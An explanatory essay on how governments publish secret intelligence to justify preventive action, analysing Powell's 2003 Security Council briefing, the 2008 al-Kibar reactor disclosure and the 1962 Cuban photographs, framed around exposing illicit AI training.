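# Publishing intelligence to justify preventive action: Powell's 2003 UN briefing, the 2008 al-Kibar disclosure, and evidence of illicit AI training

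## Why do governments publish secret intelligence about a threat?

Governments keep most of their intelligence secret, but they sometimes publish part of it to persuade other states or their own citizens to support action against a country that denies an accusation. In 2003 the United States published intelligence to accuse Iraq of hiding weapons of mass destruction, and its main claims proved false. In 2008 it released photographs of what it said was a secret Syrian nuclear reactor, and international inspectors later supported the claim. A state that caught another at illicit AI training (training an AI model in breach of an agreed limit or a legal restriction, for example on computing power or chips) would have similar reasons to publish some of its evidence and withhold the rest.

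US Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, six weeks before the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. He said he had come to support the findings of the two chief inspectors, Hans Blix of UNMOVIC (the UN commission that inspected Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles) and Mohamed ElBaradei of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and to add what the United States knew (Powell, 2003, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*). American forces were already deploying to the Persian Gulf, as the introduction to Powell's *Remarks to the United Nations Security Council* (2003) noted nine days later. Powell asked the Council how much longer it would put up with Iraq's breaches of Resolution 1441, which had threatened "serious consequences" the previous November. He said that leaving Saddam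 Hussein with weapons of mass destruction for a few more months or years was not an option. The Council's members agreed that Iraq must disarm but differed over how much more time to give it, according to *Security Council United on Need to Disarm Iraq* (Aita, 2003), an account by a correspondent of the US government's own news service.

Israel destroyed a building near al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007, but the United States did not publish its evidence that the building was a nuclear reactor until 24 April 2008. That day, unnamed senior intelligence officials and a senior administration official briefed reporters, and the Federation of American Scientists published the transcript as *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). The officials hoped that publicity would push North Korea, which they said had helped build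 the reactor, to account fully for its nuclear dealings. They also hoped that other states would help press Syria to change its policies. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) told Syria to "come clean" and called on all governments to enforce the UN Security Council's resolutions on Iran.

Powell sought support for a war that his own government was preparing, while the officials in 2008 discussed an attack that another state had already carried out. They said that Israel had neither sought nor received Washington's approval, but that they understood its action. They had waited seven months mainly because they feared that immediate disclosure would make Syria feel obliged to retaliate, which might lead to a wider war. Protecting spies had little to do with it. The delay was unpopular in Congress. The administration had briefed 22 members the previous autumn, and The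 Washington Times (2008) reported that leading congressmen complained of a "veil of secrecy".

### Prevention, pre-emption and the terms of intelligence

Both disclosures concerned preventive action, which means using force or other coercion to stop a threat that may grow later. Pre-emption, by contrast, usually means responding to an attack that is about to happen. The reactor at al-Kibar held no fuel when Israel struck it, and the American officials knew of no plant in the area that could have extracted plutonium from its spent fuel, so a Syrian bomb was not imminent. Powell asked whether the world should run the risk that Saddam Hussein would "some day" use his weapons.

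Lawyers use "pre-emptive" and "preventive" less consistently than this. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024), a restatement of the law by a group of international experts, notes that both terms are used for force against a threat that is not imminent. France accepts "pre-emptive" self-defence against a cyberattack that is certain and about to start, but rejects "preventive" self-defence. In a 2017 lecture, Australia's attorney-general rejected "preemptive" self-defence, by which he meant roughly what France calls "preventive".

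The difference changes what a government has to prove. A state that expects an attack tomorrow can point to conduct, such as a missile on its launcher. A state that acts early has to rely, as Graham's manual puts it, on the other side's presumed intent and its means. Photographs can show means much more easily than intent. Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, describes the same gap before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Commercial satellites and phone cameras had shown the troops to everyone, but a European diplomat could still say he saw no intention to use them. The United States then published secret intelligence about Russian plans, partly to undermine the pretexts it expected Moscow to offer.

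Powell told the Council that his material came from telephone conversations intercepted by the United States and others (signals intelligence), satellite photographs (imagery intelligence) and people who had risked their lives (human intelligence). Officials call the people, devices and techniques behind all three "sources and methods", and protecting them is the standard reason for declining to answer a question. At the 2008 briefing, a reporter asked whether American agencies had taken the al-Kibar photographs or received them from another country's service. The official would say only that "we acquired the photos".

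Intelligence agencies also grade their judgements as high, medium or low confidence, depending on how much evidence supports them. The 2008 briefing was unusually candid about the confidence levels of four judgements that officials had given President Bush. They had high confidence that the building was a nuclear reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade. At the time of the strike, they had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this particular reactor, and that confidence rose afterwards. They had only low confidence that its plutonium was meant for weapons, because the agencies had not found the other parts of a weapons programme.

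The reporters found this last point hard to accept, and one asked whether anybody had told the Israelis. The officials insisted that they believed the reactor was for weapons, since they could see no other use for it; the label described the amount of evidence, not the strength of their belief. The distinction is coherent, but few listeners will make it unprompted. The White House statement of the same day avoided the problem by leaving out the grades and saying there was "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

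### The disclosure dilemma

A government that wants people to believe its intelligence has to reveal some of it, but each detail that makes the claim believable may also show the target how the government found out. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe this choice between credibility and caution in a 2019 essay on Good Authority. Once a target learns how its enemies are watching, it can switch from mobile phones to couriers, or build its next nuclear plant underground, where aircraft and satellites cannot see it. It can also imprison or kill the insiders who talked.

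Withholding evidence can leave a claim unresolved. In 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency asserted, without offering evidence, that Russia had carried out nuclear tests with an explosive yield. The Russian foreign ministry called the claim a crude provocation, and outsiders had no evidence for judging which side was right. The same month the US military released a video of an Iranian vessel apparently removing an unexploded mine from a tanker, and even allies doubted what it showed. A government can therefore accept some of the harm of disclosure and still fail to persuade. Carnegie and Carson add that the trade-off is harsher for a government with a record of misleading claims, and they count the Iraqi case as part of such a record.

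Sometimes a president decides that publishing intelligence would do more harm than keeping it secret. Before the 1960 election, Dwight Eisenhower had photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, that undercut the popular belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. He did not publish them, and the public kept worrying about a "missile gap" that did not exist. As a middle course, a government can show its evidence privately to an international body. Powell said that the United States was giving the inspectors all the relevant information it could, and in 2008 the White House was briefing the IAEA.

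### The Cuban photographs of 1962

Unlike Eisenhower, John F. Kennedy made his U-2 photographs public. On 14 October 1962 a U-2 crossed Cuba and took 928 photographs, in which analysts found Soviet missile sites. Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" of the island on 22 October, a preventive action short of war. Three days later Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the UN, presented photographs of the missiles to the Security Council, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* recounts. A Soviet report on the session, in the Wilson Center's digital archive, dismisses the photographs as fabrications by American intelligence.

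Washington withheld many details when it released photographs of the Cuban missile sites. *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (Kent, 1972) is an insider's account, written for the CIA's then-secret journal by the man who carried the pictures to Paris. Before French journalists saw the prints, Kent cut off the headings, removed the small inset maps, and blotted out place names and numbers. His colleague in London was allowed to call the sites typical but not to say how many there were. The aircraft's altitude was also secret. Even so, on the morning of his own briefing, Kent found in a Paris newspaper a picture he had no authority to show the press, because the embassy in London had released the whole set the night before.

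Nobody mentioned Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who had been passing documents to the CIA and its British counterpart, including field manuals for the kind of missile now in Cuba. Sidney Graybeal, who ran the CIA's missile and space division, explained in an interview on a George Washington University site that only the manuals showed how long a crew needed to set up, fuel and fire a missile. Photographs of test ranges and radio signals from missiles in flight had already shown what the weapons were and how far they could go. Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, told SPYSCAPE's *Cuban Missile Crisis* that Penkovsky knew nothing of Khrushchev's plans and was in no position to, though popular accounts sometimes credit him with revealing them.

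The two sources carried very different risks. Moscow already knew about the U-2 and what it could do, and Harrington suggests that this probably made Kennedy's decision easier. Exposing Penkovsky would have endangered his life. The Soviets executed him in May 1963, and late in his career as a spy, Graybeal had begun to suspect from the quality of his reports that they had found him out. But even an opponent who knows that a camera exists may learn something from seeing its best pictures. Carnegie and Carson judge, from memos since declassified, that showing the U-2 pictures did considerable damage to American intelligence collection.

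Kent, who watched people look at Stevenson's photographs, thought they needed expert interpretation, despite their reputation as self-evident proof. A layman could recognise an airfield, and perhaps the star-shaped layout of a Soviet anti-aircraft site, but the long-range missile sites looked like some tanks and trucks in a field. Everyone except the trained interpreters had to accept on faith what the objects were, and even that the landscape was Cuba. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, and Charles de Gaulle relied on their trust in Kennedy. Macmillan looked at the prints for a few seconds, and de Gaulle said that he did not need them, since Kennedy would not have sent so eminent an envoy to misinform him.

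Journalists had less reason to trust American intelligence. André Fontaine of *Le Monde* had written that it sometimes made mistakes, and Kent began their meeting by admitting that neither of them had the skill to verify the pictures. Fontaine replied that he was ready to believe them, because Fidel Castro had complained the day before about American aircraft over Cuba. Castro had little interest in helping Washington, though his complaint confirmed only that the flights had taken place.

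### What the law asks a state to show

The Security Council's members are governments that vote according to their interests and judgement, and unlike a court, they have no procedure that obliges them to test evidence such as a photograph or a recording before they act on it. Even who must prove what is open to argument. In international courts, the party that relies on a fact has to establish it, as Green explains in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*. Powell told the Council that Resolution 1441 had put the burden on Iraq to disarm, not on the inspectors to find what Iraq had hidden. The resolution gave him grounds for this by treating a false or incomplete declaration as a breach, but it also left Iraq having to prove that it did not have banned weapons.

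How strong the proof must be is no more settled. Green finds four standards in the decisions of international tribunals:

- prima facie evidence, which merely points towards the claim;
- a preponderance, or balance of probabilities, which makes the claim more likely than not;
- clear and convincing evidence, which makes it substantially more likely than not;
- proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The International Court of Justice has never said which of these standards a state must meet when it claims self-defence. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, it rejected several pieces of evidence as insufficient without saying what would have been enough. Green wants one explicit standard for all such claims. The Court has preferred to adjust the standard to each case. Bills, in a Lund University thesis, describes this practice as flexible but bounded.

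Some governments have proposed their own test. The United States in 2016, and Britain and Australia in 2017, said that a state may treat an attack as imminent if it has a "reasonable and objective basis" for doing so, a phrase from an article by the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem. Just Security's *Self-Defense in International Law* (2019) calls this test dangerously unclear and argues that it could require less than even the balance of probabilities. That reading seems a little harsh, because Bethlehem asks in a footnote for "a high degree of confidence" and for all the information reasonably available. But the state applies the test to itself, using information it need not show anybody, and the same article observes that states seldom present what they relied on.

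None of these standards specifies how much a government should publish before it uses force, and all of them concern an attack that has happened or is imminent. According to Graham's manual, force in self-defence against any other threat is unlawful, and on that view better photographs would make no legal difference. The Security Council can still authorise force, so a state that wants to act early has a legal as well as a political reason to present its intelligence to the Council.

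Not everyone accepts such a strict rule. After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 to prevent a future nuclear threat, one contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, counted the operation among recent attempts to test the limits of self-defence. *Evaluating Israel's Strikes in Iran* (2025), on the same blog, argued that the two countries were already at war and that the strikes met the criteria for preventive self-defence in any case. That December, Just Security's *2026 JAB Syllabus Supplement* (2025) still included a discussion question for students on what evidence a state should present to show that an attack is imminent.

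## What did Powell show the Security Council in 2003?

Colin Powell's briefing of 5 February 2003 was a speech illustrated with three intercepted conversations, a short video and 45 slides. CNN's *Colin Powell Addresses Security Council* (2003) carried it live, and the presenter remarked that 13 of the 15 members had sent foreign ministers. Joschka Fischer of Germany, who chaired the meeting, asked speakers to keep to seven minutes. Powell spoke for about 90 minutes, by Iraq's count. Nobody cross-examined him, though members could put questions to Blix and ElBaradei over lunch.

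Powell began with Iraq's efforts to deceive the inspectors, then turned to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, missiles and drones. He finished with terrorism and human rights. The order helped his case because once listeners had accepted that Iraq hid things, he could treat an inspector's failure to find a weapon as a sign that Iraq had hidden it well.

The verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *4701st meeting* (2003) includes the full English translations of the recordings that the American delegation showed on screen, so readers can compare what the audience heard with Powell's interpretation of it.

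### Three intercepted conversations

Powell dated the first recording to 26 November 2002, the day before inspections resumed. In the translation, a colonel in the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, tells a brigadier general that he has a "modified vehicle" from the al-Kindi company and asks what to say if someone coming with ElBaradei sees it. The general, who seems surprised, promises to visit in the morning because he is worried that the colonel's men still have something. The colonel replies that they have "evacuated everything". Neither man explains what the vehicle was for or what the unit had evacuated.

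Powell said the officers were worried because the vehicle was something they should not have, and that al-Kindi was well known for its work on prohibited weapons. He took "evacuated" to mean that they had moved things out of the inspectors' sight instead of destroying them or handing them over. This is a fair reading of a rather furtive conversation, and it supports the claim that Iraq was concealing something, though it does not establish that Iraq was concealing a weapon of mass destruction. Later in the speech, Powell said the two Iraqis in the recording had talked about "the need to hide" the vehicle, though neither had said that in the translation.

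Inspectors found 12 empty chemical warheads on 16 January 2003, and four days later Iraq promised to search for more. The second recording is from 30 January. In the translation, an officer at Republican Guard headquarters warns an officer in the field about an inspection of his ammunition, in case there is "by chance forbidden ammo". He mentions an earlier message telling the field officer to "inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas", then orders him to destroy that message after carrying out its instructions, so that no one will see it.

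Powell changed this conversation when he read it back to the Council. He turned the instruction to inspect into an instruction to "clear out all of the areas", and he added a sentence, "Make sure there is nothing there", that does not appear in the translation. An order to clear out the areas sounds like concealment, which Powell wanted the recording to show, whereas an army that was keeping its government's promise might well order its officers to look through scrap heaps for stray shells.

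The order to destroy the message is suspicious on either reading. A United Nations press release, *Briefing Security Council, US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence of Iraq's Failure to Disarm* (2003), reports that Powell asked why Iraq would destroy the proof if it was only keeping its promise to search. That passage is in neither the verbatim record nor the White House transcript, so the press officer may have worked from a prepared text that Powell did not follow. The argument in the press release is better than the one he made, because it addresses the innocent explanation directly.

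Powell played the third recording in the part of his speech about chemical weapons. He said the speakers were two commanders in the Second Republican Guard Corps, recorded a few weeks earlier. One of them dictates an order to a Captain Ibrahim, who repeats each phrase as he writes it down. The order is to remove the expression "nerve agents" wherever it comes up in the wireless instructions.

Powell said the senior officer was afraid that someone was listening, which seems likely enough. But Powell then spoke as if he were the officer, using words that nobody on the recording had said: "Do not give any evidence that we have these horrible agents." He told the Council that Iraq did have the agents and that "this kind of conversation confirms it". If the translation was right, the recording showed that the words "nerve agents" had appeared in Iraqi instructions and that an officer wanted them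 removed. An army can also mention nerve agents when it tells its own troops how to protect themselves, and Powell did not show the instructions.

Most people in the chamber had to trust the American government about who was speaking on the recordings, when they spoke and what the Arabic meant. Iraq's ambassador, Mohammed Aldouri, could understand the Arabic himself. He told the Council that he had smiled at certain words, which he declined to translate. He also said that modern technology made such recordings easy to fabricate, but he gave no evidence that these were fake.

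### Bunkers and trucks from above

Before showing the first satellite photograph, Powell warned that such images were hard for the average person to interpret and "hard for me". He said that specialists spent years learning to read them and that he would explain what they had seen. Kent had noticed the same difficulty with the Cuban photographs in 1962.

The first images showed an ammunition depot at Taji, one of about 65 such depots in Iraq. Coloured outlines marked 15 bunkers, and Powell said the four in red were "active chemical munitions bunkers". As evidence, he showed a close-up of one of the four, with arrows pointing to a small structure and a truck. He said the structure held special guards and leak-monitoring equipment, and the truck was a decontamination vehicle in case of an accident. He called both "signature" items, meaning features that analysts associate with chemical storage.

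The strength of that argument depends on how often the same features appear at depots with only ordinary ammunition. A truck that analysts see only beside chemical weapons is much stronger evidence than one that also visits other bunkers, perhaps for fire safety. Powell did not say how often that happened, and a layman looking at the screen could not have told a decontamination vehicle from any other truck.

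Beside the close-up, Powell showed a picture from 22 December, in which the vehicles and tents had gone from two of the bunkers and a UN convoy was arriving. He said that the Iraqis had "sanitized" the bunkers and that the inspectors found nothing, which raised a "worrisome suspicion" that someone had tipped Iraq off. He thus treated both the presence of the guards and truck and their later absence as evidence of chemical weapons. Powell dated the second picture but not the first. Blix told the Council on 14 February that the two were taken several weeks apart and that the activity could just as easily have been routine. *Letter from Iraq to the UN Secretary-General* (Aldouri and Sabri, 2003) quoted this remark.

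Three more photographs showed trucks at two missile sites and at a facility that Powell linked to biological weapons, all in the weeks before inspections resumed. One of the missile sites also had a crane. Powell said that American analysts had seen such "housecleaning" at close to 30 sites. He had introduced the photographs by saying they indicated that banned materials had recently been moved, but he then conceded, "We do not know precisely what Iraq was moving". Aldouri and Sabri accepted one picture of a missile-testing site as genuine, but said that the Iraqis in it were working on an old rocket with a permitted range of 70 kilometres.

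Powell showed photographs of al-Musayyib, a chemical complex that he said Iraq used to send chemical weapons to the field. An image from May 2002 showed cargo vehicles and, by his account, a decontamination vehicle. An image from July showed bare ground where bulldozers had scraped away the topsoil. Powell said that the Iraqis had removed "the crust of the Earth" to get rid of chemical traces. He also said that a human source had confirmed the movement of chemical weapons at the site at that time, and he stressed that his case rested on the photographs and the source together.

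In principle, this is how corroboration should work. A satellite photograph cannot show what is inside a crate and a witness may lie, but a liar is unlikely to describe by chance the same place and time that a satellite photographed. This holds only if the photograph and the testimony are independent. They would not be fully independent if the source had heard what the Americans were looking for, or if the analysts had identified the truck with his story in mind. Powell seems to have anticipated part of this objection, since he said that it was not a matter of "an individual seeing the photo". But he did not tell the Council who the source was or how he knew, and ministers had no means of finding out.

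### Drawings of mobile laboratories

Powell showed the Security Council drawings of factories on trucks and railway wagons for making biological weapons. He called these one of the most worrisome things in the intelligence file, but he had no photograph of them. The Americans had based the drawings on accounts from four human sources.

The first source was an Iraqi chemical engineer who, Powell said, had supervised one of these factories, had been present during production, and had been on the site in 1998 when an accident killed 12 technicians. The engineer also said that production always began at midnight on Thursday because Iraq did not expect inspectors on the Muslim holy day. His story later turned out to be false. Powell said the second source, a civil engineer, had confirmed that there were transportable facilities on trailers. The third, whom Powell described only as being "in a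 position to know", reported production units on trailers and rail cars. The fourth, a major who had defected, described mobile research laboratories rather than factories.

Based on this testimony, Powell said that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories, on perhaps 18 trucks, and that they could make enough dry agent in a month to kill "thousands upon thousands of people". He said that the Americans knew what the fermenters, tanks and pumps looked like and how they fitted together, and he called the sources' descriptions "highly detailed and extremely accurate".

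The drawings could show that the descriptions were detailed, but not that they were accurate. An illustrator can draw an equally convincing picture from a detailed lie. Powell's only support for the accuracy of the descriptions was that his sources agreed, and the Council could not tell whether their accounts were independent. The same day, Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat* (2003) that the claims might well be true but might also be exaggerations by defectors eager to prove their worth.

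Aldouri pointed out that Blix had said the day before that UNMOVIC had found no proof of such vehicles. Powell had already answered that objection by asking how long inspectors would need to find even one of 18 trucks among the thousands on Iraq's roads. This argument made the claim almost impossible to refute by inspection.

Powell presented older and better-documented material alongside the drawings. Iraq had admitted to making 8,500 litres of anthrax, and UNSCOM, the inspection body that preceded UNMOVIC, estimated that it could have made 25,000. Powell reminded the Council that a small amount of dry anthrax had shut down the US Senate in 2001, and said that Saddam Hussein had not verifiably accounted for even a teaspoonful. He also played a video, which UNSCOM had obtained years before, of an Iraqi Mirage jet spraying what he said was 2,000 litres of simulated anthrax. This material was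 good evidence of what Iraq had done in the past, and it made Powell's claim about the trucks, which concerned the present, easier to believe.

### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear part of the speech focused on high-strength aluminium tubes that, by Powell's account, Iraq had tried to buy from 11 countries. His slides showed the tubes, and the dispute was over their purpose rather than their existence. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at great speed inside thin-walled tubes called rotors, and Powell said most American experts thought Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes as rotors. Other experts, and the Iraqis, said they were casings for small artillery rockets.

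The tubes were the only main exhibit for which Powell set out the rival explanation himself. He then made two points that he called uncontroversial: every expert who had examined the tubes agreed that they could be adapted for centrifuges, and the rules forbade Iraq to buy them for any purpose. Both points could also be true of rocket casings, so neither settled the experts' disagreement about what Iraq meant to do with the tubes.

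Powell then gave his own opinion, speaking "just as an old army trooper" and not as an expert on centrifuges. He found it odd that Iraq wanted the tubes made to a much finer tolerance than the United States required for comparable rockets. Successive batches had also met higher and higher specifications, and the latest had an anodised coating on very smooth surfaces. He asked why Iraq would take such trouble over something that would soon blow itself to shrapnel. He also said, without offering documents for either claim, that Iraqi officials had negotiated for a plant to make magnets of the same weight as those in Iraq's old centrifuges, and that front companies had looked for machines that could balance rotors.

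Powell concluded by acknowledging that "people will continue to debate this issue," then stated his own certainty: "but there is no doubt in my mind."

### Drones, missiles and al-Qaeda

Cirincione thought that only one exhibit, a less famous one about Iraqi drones, clearly demonstrated a new weapons capability. Iraq had declared that its drones could fly 80 kilometres. Powell showed the track of a test flight on 27 June 2002 in which, he said, a small drone had flown 500 kilometres on autopilot in a racetrack pattern. The Council had to trust the tracking data, but it did not have to guess anyone's intentions, and inspectors could compare the figure with Iraq's declaration. The track did not show that the drone carried a biological weapon, and Powell said only that Iraq "could use" such aircraft for that purpose.

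Powell made a similar comparison with two photographs of missile-engine test stands. The new stand's exhaust vent was five times as long as the old one's, and he concluded that Iraq intended the new stand for missiles with a range of 1,200 kilometres.

Powell's evidence linking Baghdad to al-Qaeda came mostly from detainees, a defector and foreign security services, though he also showed an aerial picture of a camp in north-eastern Iraq and a chart of a network in Europe. He acknowledged that the camp was outside the territory Saddam Hussein controlled, but said that Baghdad had an agent among the leaders of the group that ran the area. For the most serious charge, that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members in chemical or biological weapons, he relied on the story of one captured operative, whom he did not name.

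### How certain Powell sounded

Early in the speech Powell told the Council that "solid sources" backed every statement he made. "These are not assertions," he said; they were "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". He used the word "facts" again for a series of reports about scientists, including one for whom, he said, Iraqi officials had forged a death certificate before sending him into hiding. He showed the audience nothing to support these reports. Calling them facts put what an unnamed person had told an intelligence service on a level with things that anyone could look up.

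Powell's best-known phrase, "irrefutable and undeniable", referred to his conclusion that Iraq was in further material breach of Resolution 1441, because its declaration was incomplete and it had failed to cooperate. He prefaced this conclusion with "I believe". The claim was narrower than people tend to remember, and he could argue it from Blix's own complaints without producing any weapons.

Powell was almost as categorical about the weapons themselves. He said "there can be no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had biological weapons, and later that "Saddam Hussain has chemical weapons." He called 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent a "conservative estimate" of the stockpile. Yet a few minutes earlier he had explained that the United States had evidence that the old chemical weapons had existed, but no evidence from Iraq that anyone had destroyed them. That was a strong reason to press Iraq for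 an explanation, but Powell treated the lack of evidence as proof that Iraq still had a stockpile.

Powell used softer words in places, such as "perhaps 18" trucks and "up to a few dozen" Scud-type missiles. But he gave no confidence levels, as officials would for their judgements about Syria in 2008. He presented both the drone and the mobile laboratories as things the United States knew about, so a minister in the chamber could not have known that the cases for them were of very different quality.

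### What the Council said

Ten of the Council's other 14 members asked that day for inspections to continue: China, Russia, France, Germany, Mexico, Chile, Cameroon, Angola, Guinea and Syria. Pakistan wanted to wait for the inspectors' conclusions. Britain, Spain and Bulgaria accepted Powell's evidence most readily, though Spain and Bulgaria said peace was still possible. RFE/RL (2003), an American-funded broadcaster, judged that the strongest support came from Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, who called the case "most powerful and authoritative".

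No Council member disputed any particular exhibit. Most thanked Powell and proposed handing his material to the inspectors. China's foreign minister said that inspectors could evaluate it through on-the-spot inspections, and Igor Ivanov of Russia called for "direct on-site verification". Powell had presented the information to show that the inspections were failing, but Ivanov said it "convincingly" showed why they had to go on.

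Dominique de Villepin, the French foreign minister, proposed doubling or tripling the number of inspectors, setting up a body to watch the sites they had already visited, and creating a centre to supply them with intelligence in real time. France also offered observer aircraft. Straw had argued earlier in the meeting that without Iraq's full cooperation, even the best inspectors could not be sure of finding everything in so large a country. Ana Palacio of Spain, who spoke after de Villepin, similarly argued that Iraq lacked the will to disarm and that more inspectors would not provide it.

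The Council was not, on the whole, divided over whether Iraq had weapons. De Villepin himself said that French evidence suggested possible stocks of anthrax and botulinum toxin, and Fischer said that the American findings coincided in part with German information. But de Villepin also asked how far the nature and scope of the threat justified force, and Powell's exhibits did little to answer that question. In Cirincione's view, the Council already believed that Saddam Hussein was a liar but wanted proof that he had the weapons and that the danger was urgent, and most members thought that inspections and sanctions were containing him.

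Aldouri weakened Iraq's reply by mixing a sound point, that 575 inspections at 321 sites had so far turned up no banned programme, with a general denial and a suggestion of forgery. Iraq's longer letter of 19 February was more specific. Powell had called the 2,000 pages that inspectors found in a scientist's home "dramatic confirmation" of concealment. The letter said, for instance, that those pages repeated material Iraq had given the IAEA in 1994. By then, VOA reported, Powell had already told the Senate that he had noticed "some shift in attitude" among Council members, although none of them had announced one in their statements on 5 February.

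### What Americans thought

Powell was well placed to persuade the American public. Just before the speech, Gallup (2003) found that 63% of Americans trusted him more than President Bush to make decisions about Iraq, while 24% trusted Bush more. The figures below, from Moore (2003), *Public Rallying Around Bush's Call for War*, and a later Gallup report, show how opinion changed around the time of the speech.

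| Dates of poll in 2003 | Favour invading Iraq | Favour invading even without a new UN vote |
|---|---|---|
| 23–25 January | 52% | not reported |
| 31 January–2 February | 58% | 33% |
| 7–9 February | 63% | 39% |
| 17–19 February | 59% | 30% |

The first rise followed Bush's State of the Union address, so Powell's briefing can account for only the five-point rise between the second and third polls. Each poll surveyed about a thousand people, so a rise of that size is barely larger than chance could produce. Within two weeks, most of it had disappeared, and support for acting without the UN was lower than before he spoke. Large anti-war demonstrations took place during those two weeks.

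A survey that interviewed the same people twice gives a better measure of the speech's effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Many Desire U.N. Backing for War on Iraq* (2003) reported on 809 adults whom its pollsters interviewed a few days before the briefing and again a few days after. Support for a war with some allies but without the Security Council's approval rose from 50% to 55%. Among those who had followed the speech or heard about it, 10% said it had changed their minds in favour of military action and 4% said it had changed them against. About seven in ten agreed that the United States had proved that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Most people who found Powell convincing therefore either already supported the war or still did not support it after the speech.

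In Moore's figures, the share of Americans who were certain that Iraq had biological or chemical weapons rose from 50% to 56%, and the share certain that it had facilities for making weapons of mass destruction rose from 46% to 55%. The share certain of ties to al-Qaeda stayed at 39%. Detainees' stories may have impressed people less than recordings and satellite pictures, although the drawings of laboratories, which supported the more successful charges, also relied on human sources. The Pew Research Center's *Powell Reversed the Trend but not the Tenor of Public Opinion*, a review of that week's polls, also found that the al-Qaeda link was the least persuasive part of his case.

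The speech had less effect abroad. *Victory still in the balance in the battle for hearts and minds* (Curtice, 2003) described European electorates as still unpersuaded a week later. American support for removing Saddam Hussein by force had been higher before the speech, at 74% in February 1999, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *With 20-Year Hindsight, Public Opinion and the Iraq War*.

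After the speech, only 36% of Americans thought Iraq was an immediate threat to the United States, up from 29% the week before. Another 56% called it a long-term threat, and that group favoured an invasion by 55% to 42%. Many Americans were therefore willing to support a preventive war in the strict sense, meaning a war against a danger they did not think was immediate.

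## What was wrong with Powell's evidence, and who could have known?

After the invasion, American forces searched Iraq and did not find the weapons Powell had described. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the investigation, found no evidence that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear weapons programme after 1991, no stocks of biological agent, no mobile factories and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. Two official inquiries then examined how the intelligence agencies had gone wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported unanimously in July 2004 and gave a chapter to Powell's speech. A commission appointed by President Bush reported in 2005, and its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, found failings at every stage from collecting information to explaining it.

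The Commission said the agencies "should have been less wrong" and more open about how little they knew. It did not blame them for suspecting a government that had hidden weapons before, and it accepted that only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy old stocks.

Almost everything in the speech came from earlier intelligence work, above all the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies. Some of the sources were lying. In other cases, analysts misjudged the purpose of real equipment, such as tubes and trucks. Powell also went further in several places than the reports he relied on. Most of these faults were detectable before the war, though usually by different people.

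### Curveball and the major

The Iraqi engineer who had supposedly supervised a mobile biological weapons factory was a defector code-named Curveball. He was a fabricator, and according to the Commission he supplied virtually all of the agencies' information about such factories. CIA analysts gave his stories too much weight because they fit what the analysts already believed. The agencies gave the Senate committee 95 reports from his debriefings, but only one American intelligence official had met him before the war.

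That official was a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA, which he advised on biological weapons. He had seen Curveball once, in May 2000, when Curveball arrived with a terrible hangover for an appointment he had known about. One hangover proves little, as the official partly admitted. His more serious worry was that Curveball's handlers were having great trouble with him and were trying to find out whether he was who he said he was.

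On 2 or 3 February 2003, a CIA colleague gave the official the biological section of Powell's draft. On 4 February, the day before the speech, the official emailed the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force to ask for more checks before Curveball became the "backbone" of a major finding. He also had doubts about the supporting sources. The deputy chief replied that the war was "going to happen regardless" of anything Curveball had told his handlers. He added that the people in charge probably did not much care whether Curveball knew what he was talking about.

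The deputy chief told the Senate committee that he had got the idea in his reply from the newspapers, and that he was probably trying to calm down a friend whose objections everyone had heard many times. The reply sounds as if somebody had told the CIA to keep quiet, but in the same email he invited the official to come and talk, and said that they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning if the doubts were honest. They met that evening. The official remembered hearing that the speech was too far along to change. The deputy chief could not remember whether he had said so, and believed he took no further action. CIA director George Tenet said afterwards that the agency's officials should have raised the doubts so that Powell could hear them.

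The Iraqi major, Powell's fourth source, should have been easier to catch. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had brought him to the Defense Intelligence Agency's attention in February 2002. By May the agency had issued a "fabrication notice", which warns other agencies that a source has made things up. His one report stayed in circulation anyway, and analysts used it in the October estimate and again in the speech. An officer who knew about the notice attended two of the meetings at which Powell's team went through the draft. The draft did not show which service had handled the major, a detail agencies leave out to protect people, so the officer did not realise that this was the same man and did not object.

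No uniform rule required an agency that discovered a fabrication to recall or reissue the source's reports so that analysts would stop relying on them. The Commission thought such a rule could have prevented the mistake.

Nobody outside the government could have found this out, since Powell gave no names. The matter remained unsettled for a time even after the invasion. American forces found two truck trailers, which the CIA concluded were part of a production line for biological weapons. The Associated Press review *Powell's case for war* (August 2003) reported that investigators had found no trace of biological agents on the trailers. Iraqis said the equipment made hydrogen for weather balloons, and the State Department's intelligence staff doubted the CIA's conclusion.

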